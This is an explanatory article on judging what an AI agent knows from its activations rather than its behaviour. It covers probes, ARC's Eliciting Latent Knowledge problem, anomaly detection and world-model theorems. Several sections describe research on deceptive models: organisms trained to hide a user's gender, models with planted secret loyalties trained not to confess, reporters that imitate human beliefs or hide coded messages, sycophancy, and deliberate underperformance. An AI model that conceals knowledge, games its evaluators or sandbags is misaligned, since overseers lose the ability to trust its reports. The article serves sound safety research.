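# Assessing what an AI agent knows from its internal states rather than its behaviour

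## What it means to ask what an agent knows

To assess what an AI agent knows from its internal states, researchers examine the numbers its neural network computes while it works, rather than relying on what the agent says or does. The network can represent facts that the agent's words and actions do not show. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model represents and could use but does not state by default. The model under examination, called the *subject model*, may be a chatbot, a program that writes and runs code, a game player or the controller of a robot.

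Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short problem statement by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that if systems know things that people do not, people cannot be sure of recovering that information. Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC posed the best-known version of the problem, which is how to train a component to report what a model has worked out.

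A language model's internal state can distinguish between cases that its answers treat the same. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or a swap of two nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the moment of answering. The classifier ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time on types of argument it had never seen.

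### From question to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through the model's layers in sequence. An *activation* is the list that the model computes at one layer for one position in the input. Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about ten million numbers.

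In a transformer, the type of network behind most of today's language models, each layer reads the vector (list of numbers) it receives, computes a change and adds it to that vector. If the incoming vector is *h* and the change is *d*, the outgoing vector is *h* + *d*. This running total is called the *residual stream*. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares it to a bank of sliders that the layers push up or down, each representing the degree to which some property is present.

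Beckmann gives a simplified account of how a model continues the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head (a component that moves information between positions) copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Another component merges the two names into a single feature for the person. It then adds what the network's weights (the fixed numbers set by training) associate with that person, such as playing basketball, which the input doesn't mention. Another attention head carries this information to the last position, where the model picks the next word.

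After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. If only YES and NO are allowed, the answer depends only on the *margin*, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. The model answers YES if the margin is positive. Reducing the vector's thousands of numbers to the margin can lose information, and so can reducing the margin to its sign.

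A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from a subject model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Because it uses the activation vector directly, it can detect information that is missing from the margin or its sign.

### Scoring a reading

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

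Suppose a model's margins for two valid conclusions are 6 and 4, and its margins for two invalid ones are 5 and 2. Of the four ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one, the valid conclusion has the higher margin in three (6 against 5, 6 against 2, 4 against 2) and the lower in one (4 against 5), so the AUROC is 0.75. But all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right on only half of them. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 3 makes three of the four answers right, but the AUROC is still 0.75 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

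Something very similar happened in Qwen3-0.6B. The margin ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on 29 of their 30 types of argument, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

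Comparing AUROC across layers also shows where in the network the verdict forms. Probes on the first few layers scored 0.60 at best, but by layer 16 the score rose to about 0.95. This suggests that the model computes the verdict across its layers rather than simply picking it up from the wording.

### What the assessor can see

Methods differ in how much access to the subject model they require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With *black-box access*, the assessor can send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. *White-box access* lets the assessor see everything, including activations and weights, and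 retrain the model.

Probes need activations, but repairing Qwen3-0.6B's answers required only the scores for two tokens, so an assessor with grey-box access could have done it.

Outside evaluators of the most capable commercial models often get only black-box access, and only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to provide "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code's three standards as three levels of access: black-box access with minimal information about the model as "best practice", grey-box access with substantial information as "the state of the art", and white-box access with comprehensive information as "more innovative". Theorems as well as experiments can help determine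 how much black-box access can establish in principle.

### Active and stored knowledge

Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* beliefs, which are active at the moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a person holds without thinking of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. His belief is occurrent when he has that thought and only dispositional the rest of the time.

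*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies the distinction to neural networks, where activations would encode what is occurrent and weights would encode what is dispositional. Beckmann suggests the same mapping but says it needs more work. For example, the link from Michael Jordan to basketball is in the weights even while the model processes a cake recipe, but it reaches the activations only when the input involves Jordan.

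Reading activations can therefore reveal only occurrent knowledge, meaning what the model is drawing on as it processes a particular input. To find out whether a model has stored some fact, the assessor has to supply an input that triggers it. Failing to find the fact with the wrong input is little evidence that the model lacks it. Looking for the fact in the weights is a different task, closer to reverse-engineering the network's circuits.

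"Knowledge" is a strong word for what these readings find. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, an account much criticised since the 1960s. Researchers who study neural networks usually require less. For Villuri and colleagues, a model knows something at a given layer to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations there, and expresses it to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the answer. This definition doesn't require the model to have a justification or to use the information. Chalmers would want more. If a reading shows that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if a reading identifies a complete proposition, the system might believe it, aim to make it true, or merely suppose it.

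### Why behaviour can mislead

Behaviour can understate or misstate an agent's knowledge for at least four reasons: nobody asked, the answer format makes the knowledge hard to express, training rewarded imitation or winning approval, or the agent conceals what it knows.

Most of what a network represents at any moment is irrelevant to its task, so it never appears in the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic applied the method to its own model, Claude, on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The decoded text contained signs that Claude took the task for a test on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. The problems call for working code, so an answer need not mention whether they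 look like a test. The decoders sometimes invent details, so Anthropic looks for themes rather than single statements and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Qwen3-0.6B's misplaced cut-off is a problem with the answer format, and larger models have other format problems. Qwen3-8B got 94% of the same logic problems right when the researchers compared only its scores for YES and NO, but 85% when it wrote freely, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word. The researchers also replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter version's margin then had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Changing the cut-off could not fix that. Multiple-choice tests may cause similar losses.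 In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) recorded activations just before the first word of the answer, and in some settings a probe predicted well whether the model would succeed even though the model's accuracy had dropped. This evidence is thin because each setting had only 200 questions, with a fifth of them held out for testing.

Open questions leave more room for such losses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". *Inside-Out* measures knowledge of a fact much as AUROC does, by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This question had two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating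 them ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and a probe ranked all eight correctly.

Training can also make a model's answers differ from what it has computed. A language model first learns to continue human text, and EleutherAI notes that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation is not always the true one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contained wrongly labelled examples. The model's middle layers computed the right label, but later components copied the wrong one.

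Models tend to agree with what a user believes, a habit known as sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that it often grows stronger after training on human preferences. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that agrees might be unable to tell that the claim is wrong, or it might register the error and agree anyway. Based on tests on twelve open models, Pandey argues for the second explanation. Largely the same attention heads carry a "this is wrong" signal when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses a false one. When Pandey disabled these heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, its rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads appear to control whether the model resists the user, but it can still judge facts without them.

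A model can also conceal knowledge, acting on a fact while denying that it has it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 500 examples of advice suited to a female user, none of which stated the user's gender, and also trained it to deny knowing. When asked for the user's gender, the model replies that it has no information. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model's activations carry strong signals for "female" during that reply.

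### Model organisms

The concealing model is a *model organism*, meaning a model that researchers train to have a known quirk or secret so that they can measure how well methods find it. They can check each reading against what they planted. Nobody can be certain what an ordinary model knows, so a surprising reading from one may be a discovery or a mistake.

Cywiński and colleagues first checked that their model used its secret, the user's gender, by asking it questions whose right answer depended on that gender. They also mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in the activations that make white-box methods look better than they are.

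In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on sample conversations that display it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers added a second round of training, also in two versions, to teach them not to. Models trained on documents were still more likely to confess than models trained on conversations. A method's score on a model organism therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted, and a model that learned to conceal something during ordinary training might differ from all of these models.

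### Three questions to ask of any reading

A claim that an agent knows more than it shows raises three questions: whether the information can be read from its activations, whether the agent uses it, and whether we needed to look inside the agent to find out.

Sometimes a probe finds little in a model's internal states. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's walk on a grid and asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the ant had ended up at a given point. The model again answered YES every time. For walks of four to six moves, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.58, so this time it recovered little that was missing from the model's useless answers. For walks of two or three moves, it reached 0.70. Even a successful probe may have detected something other than the fact in question. On the logic problems, a probe still scored 0.82 when the model had seen the conclusion without any premises, presumably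 because many of the altered conclusions sound implausible on their own.

Information can be readable from an agent's internal states and still have little effect on what the agent does. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a medical hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's own replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then tried to shift the model's activations on missed hazards towards its activations on flagged ones. Their most successful attempt corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously flagged. The probe's score may partly reflect who wrote the messages, since a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from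 real patients. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message would score about 0.83.

On the logic problems, there was little need to look inside the model. Its own output scores ranked the conclusions almost as well as the probe did (0.89 compared with 0.96), and in the 8-billion-parameter version the probe's advantage shrank to 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap on factual questions. Across three models, their probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities, though the figure ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

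## Training a reporter to say what the model has worked out

A probe reads a single property, and fitting one usually requires examples with known answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set a more ambitious goal. They wanted a component, which they called the *reporter*, that could answer ordinary questions even about things no human could check. The problem is widely known as ELK.

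### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system controls them. The system is built around a *predictor*, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record if the vault carried them out. Humans rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video this model rates highest.

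The ratings depend only on the video, which is a problem if some actions interfere with the camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan locks the doors and keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time. Another plan lets a thief take the diamond but feeds the camera a recording, so the video shows a diamond 99.9% of the time. The search will choose the second plan. The owner could install more cameras, but would then have to keep ahead of the vault AI's search for plans that fool them.

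Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it could not have predicted correctly that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft. They therefore add the reporter as a second output of the same network, so it can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the humans can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

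The obvious way to train a reporter is to use situations people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch what happens and answer questions about it, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates how this could fail with a hypothetical predictor that reasons using a Bayes net, a graph of linked probabilities. Each node stands for some feature of the world, and arrows show which features depend on which. The predictor fills in the nodes for the footage and the actions, then computes probabilities for all the others. The human also reasons with a Bayes net, but with different nodes. For example, the human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault"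 and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports its location. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

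Suppose the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal (the numbers are again invented). Before watching, the human thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond will stay, and that the camera is certain to show it if it does. If the diamond is gone, the human thinks there is only a 0.9% chance that the camera would still show one. The probability that the diamond stays and appears on camera is therefore 0.9, and the probability that it is gone but the camera still shows one is 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009. After watching, the human's probability that the diamond is there is 0.9 ÷ 0.9009, or 99.9%.

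The predictor has modelled the actions in detail and gives the diamond a 2% chance of staying. It also represents the recording, which will show a diamond whether or not the diamond is there, so the video leaves its estimate at 2%. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is there.

| Invented situation | Predictor's probability that the diamond is there | Human's probability | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
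|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 99% | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 1% | 0.5% | No | No |
| A recording hides the theft | 2% | 99.9% | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations like the first two, because those are the ones people can label reliably. Both reporters get all of them right, so the data don't favour the direct translator. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 3 videos out of 1,000, a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator with a perfect predictor matches only 997.

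### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that this world is inconsistent or that training would still produce a good reporter in it. If the argument fails, the builder needs a new proposal, however unlikely the breaker's world is.

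The breaker also has to show that the model gives a clearly wrong answer even though it knows better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not formally define knowing, but they list signs of it. For instance, the model should understand the question, and some feature of its computation should track the relevant fact in a way that improves its predictions. A predictor that predicts the footage correctly because it represents the recording meets this condition. The condition is stricter than Villuri and colleagues' definition of knowing.

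*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers only plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It doesn't require the reporter to explain the technology behind a theft, or to settle borderline cases such as whether an object built atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

### Richer data

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the videos truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the viewers happen to consider only flaws 12, 17 and 90, so they see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewers will get the label wrong.

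The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful human, one who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it will miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people learn the physics they lack. However, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might produce some kinds of understanding with far less computation than assistants need to discover and explain them. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

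If people skipped the explanations and adopted whichever Bayes net predicts best, that net might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and they could then use it to label only the footage. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) calls the task of matching an unfamiliar model's parts to human concepts *ontology identification*. It treats this as a central difficulty of ELK, but leaves open whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

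### Penalties and consistency checks

If the data can't separate the two reporters, the training procedure might still favour one for its structure. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts onto ours, so penalising complexity should favour the translator. This can fail when the predictor is very large, because the mapping grows as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the rule that turns them into "three people in the room" might be longer than a description of human reasoning.

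Penalising computation time faces a similar problem, since a translator may have to consult a huge number of nodes to answer one question. But the translator can reuse the results of hard inference the predictor has already done. A human simulator might still be faster if the training questions require only easy human reasoning. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this counterexample as weaker than the earlier ones, because someone might find a dataset that forces the simulator to do hard inference.

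Rewarding a reporter for speed can also favour the wrong answer. A robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond later, but only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to take it. The reporter can therefore answer earlier by reporting what people will believe than by waiting until the truth is available.

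Consistency across different situations is harder to fake. If two break-ins are nearly identical but only one involves visible tampering, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and a person comparing its answers might find that suspicious. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, also relies on consistency between answers. The breaker responds with a reporter that learns to pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their argument for this response far from watertight, because maintaining a consistent false story might take more computation than telling the truth.

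### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder, offering up to $50,000 for a single entry. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a winning entry had to survive all the counterexamples published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 awarded. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

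One popular idea was to reward reporters for varied answers. Two worlds can produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator does not. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that computes the probabilities a human would assign to each possible world, then picks one world using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. In the example above, it would say "yes" for about 999 internal states in 1,000 and "no" for the rest, so its answers would vary without depending on whether the diamond was stolen.

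Other entrants rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A random seed would be hard for the second AI to exploit. But the reporter could hide a code in its answers about things the video doesn't show, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions stops it from using such details, but when tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant details uncertain too.

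Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. A direct translator's answers barely change. The proposal won a prize, but it assumes that small changes in the predictor's activations correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, a small change in activations, such as inserting a "not", can reverse the meaning.

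### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. A developer could tag each judgement with the evaluator's rank, so that the model learns how answers change as evaluators improve. ARC objected that the model might instead learn what the real labelling process produces at each rank. It could then behave badly when asked for a perfect evaluator's judgement, because that process never produced one.

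*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models by adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. The method trains the model's own answers, without a separate reporter.

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned on political answers with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the slant the evaluator favoured, while the test prompts described an unbiased evaluator. On 1,350 new pairs of questions, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without evaluator descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, so the method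 recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through training on slanted data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers and the related Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results, which may account for part of the gain.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of *s* for accepting it, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated *s* as a "suggestibility level" of 33% to 100%. When the researchers set the level to 0%, the model did better than one trained without the levels. Its rate of wrongly accepting answers was 21.6% compared with 47.9%, and its accuracy was 73.8% compared with 51.5%. The gain was unreliable, as the model learned to use the level in six of nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

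The levels help because of how the reward is calculated. The average value of *s* is 1, so a model that isn't given the level gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. A model that is given the level can learn that rejecting a wrong answer brings more reward whenever *s* is below 1, as it is in half of the training cases. Applying this to a level of 0% requires fairly little extrapolation. But calculating the reward also requires knowing which sums are right, and the owner of the SmartVault doesn't have the equivalent information about hidden thefts.

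Harris and colleagues acknowledge a version of ARC's objection. A model might treat the description as a clue to which real evaluator is scoring it, and discount a description that matches no real evaluator. They expect models to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but are unsure. In its prize rules, ARC also doubted that better data alone could solve ELK, and thought the training would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

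### ARC's work since the report

ARC soon turned from training reporters to explaining networks. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes starting with footage that researchers know to be free of tampering. They look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, of why the predictor expects to see a diamond. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to a video with a diamond, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber has swapped in a fake, the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the diamond appears on camera for a different reason. This approach would avoid having to translate everything the predictor represents, but ARC did not have the definition of "explanation" it requires.

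Outside researchers have tried simpler detectors. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes tests on model organisms where detectors based on internal features worked well on some tasks but not all.

By October 2024 ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the original report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). Its main technical work is now estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its outputs. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model to lower that estimate.

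Anomaly detection is an optional part of this plan. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The account also gives a reason to doubt that people could always read a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Examining a network's weights after training would be hopeless if they could hide its workings in this way, so ARC wants to track structure as it forms during training.

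In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is solvable and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He has since returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models' behaviour automatically and efficiently.

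### Is the worst case too strict?

A counterexample shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method may still work on a real network. Real networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, and a direct translator may be easier for them to learn than a human simulator. ARC wrote that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Its 2022 work on anomaly detection proposed small test problems, including a grid world with a robber, two cameras and a pressure plate under the diamond. ARC expected ordinary training to solve these problems because it saw little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn there.

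Christiano, Cotra and Xu give two reasons for the stricter standard. A method that depends on humans outsmarting AI systems could fail soon after the systems overtake them, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Worst-case research is also quick, because researchers can reject an idea on paper faster than they could run an experiment. They also see no reason for a method that fails when the predictor is a simple Bayes net to work better on a messier, more complicated real network.

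The argument about speed holds even if the worst case never happens, but the argument about sudden failure depends on how likely such a failure is. Christiano now estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In a reply to a reader, he grants that existing methods could well be good enough in principle and still fail because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

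## When behaviour is enough and when it is not

ARC's two reporters give the same answers to questions that people can check, which raises the more general question of whether behaviour can ever be enough to determine what an agent knows. Philosophers debated this about people before researchers took it up for neural networks.

### Radical interpretation

In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a translator who faces an unknown language and can observe only what its speakers do and what happens around them. Quine concluded that this evidence doesn't determine a single correct translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. His student Donald Davidson developed the exercise under the name *radical interpretation*. Davidson's interpreter also has only behaviour and its surroundings to go on, but Davidson thought that a fully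 informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs this way.

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the facts about him as a physical system, including the state of his brain and everything he does. Nobody could collect all these facts about a real person, but Chalmers points out that researchers come much closer with a neural network because they can record its weights and activations. He calls this version of the task *computational interpretation*.

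Even a complete record of one system might omit facts needed to determine what it knows. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl, the person being interpreted, without considering others of his kind. Chalmers adds relevant facts about a system's environment to the computational facts.

Whether behaviour is enough depends largely on what counts as behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to conceal a user's gender. It denied knowing the gender but gave advice that depended on it. The denials would mislead an interpreter who did not also see the advice. Davidson's view is most plausible if "behaviour" covers everything an agent would do in every possible situation. An agent's *policy* is the function that gives its action in each situation, and the strongest result in favour of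 relying on behaviour is about policies.

### What a competent agent's policy gives away

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, an assessor can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's policy, without access to the agent's weights or activations.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. When the agent takes a given action in a given state, the environment moves to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A *world model* is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

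The assessor can give the agent goals. A simple goal has one step, which is to reach some state immediately or eventually, and a longer goal is a sequence of such steps. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

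Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, *δ*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.04 must succeed at least 76.8% of the time. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

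√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5, the numerator is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.04 and a depth of 11, the denominator is 10 × 0.96 = 9.6, so the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 9.6), or about 0.23. An error that large would make the estimate poor, but at a depth of 101 the limit falls to about 0.07.

| Transition probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
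|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 11 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 961 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 101 | 0.014 |

The behaviour of an agent with a failure rate of 90% can reveal as much about what it knows as that of a far better agent, provided its goals are deep enough. But for a rare transition that happens 1% of the time, an error of 0.014 is larger than the probability itself (0.01), so the agent need not have learned that the transition happens at all.

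### Questioning an agent with either-or choices

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. The assessor offers the robot two bets on ten pushes. The robot first presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most *k* times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than *k* times.

When *k* is 6, the red bet wins 35% of the time, so a perfect robot presses the blue button. When *k* is 7, the red bet wins 62% of the time, so the robot switches to red. The assessor sees the switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates that the door opens about 70% of the time. Only the robot's first move matters, so nobody has to carry out the pushes. The assessor then repeats the procedure for every other combination of state, action and next state.

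An imperfect robot's behaviour still reveals most of what it knows. With a failure rate of 0.04, the robot can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 96% of the better one's, so both chances must be between 49% and 51%. No two bets on this door are that close, so the robot has to switch at the same point as a perfect one.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limit on what any individual transition probability could be. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that remains optimal whatever the probability is. Agents with only immediate goals can therefore be optimal without a world model.

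Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random moves, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was still 0.04 or less. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough, at least in an environment this small.

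The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The result covers agents that act at random only if their failure rate is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin. It would win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but we would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also a little weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and bets on 100 transitions (a goal depth of 201), the error is at most 0.076, compared with 0.051 under the original formula. But Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues' statement of the theorem requires.

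### Information in the policy and knowledge in the agent

The theorem is about information that the policy determines, and it doesn't show where the agent stores that information, in what form, or whether the agent uses it to plan. For example, the agent could be a giant lookup table that lists the best first move for every goal. An assessor could recover the probability that the door opens by querying the table, even though no entry represents that probability. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

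The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes it to be. To recover the agent's own model, including its errors, the assessor can use the same procedure but has to assume that the agent's choices would nearly always be good ones if the world were as it believes. This already assumes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be evidence that it has one.

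The procedure can also miss latent knowledge. An agent may have learned exactly how the door works but plan so badly that its choices don't show it. Richens and colleagues say that a probe might succeed in such a case. Qwen3-0.6B is a real example of a model whose answers don't show what it has computed, because it answers YES to every logic problem. An agent that lost some of its bets on purpose would also fail the competence condition. The theorem therefore gives only a lower bound on what a competent agent has learned.

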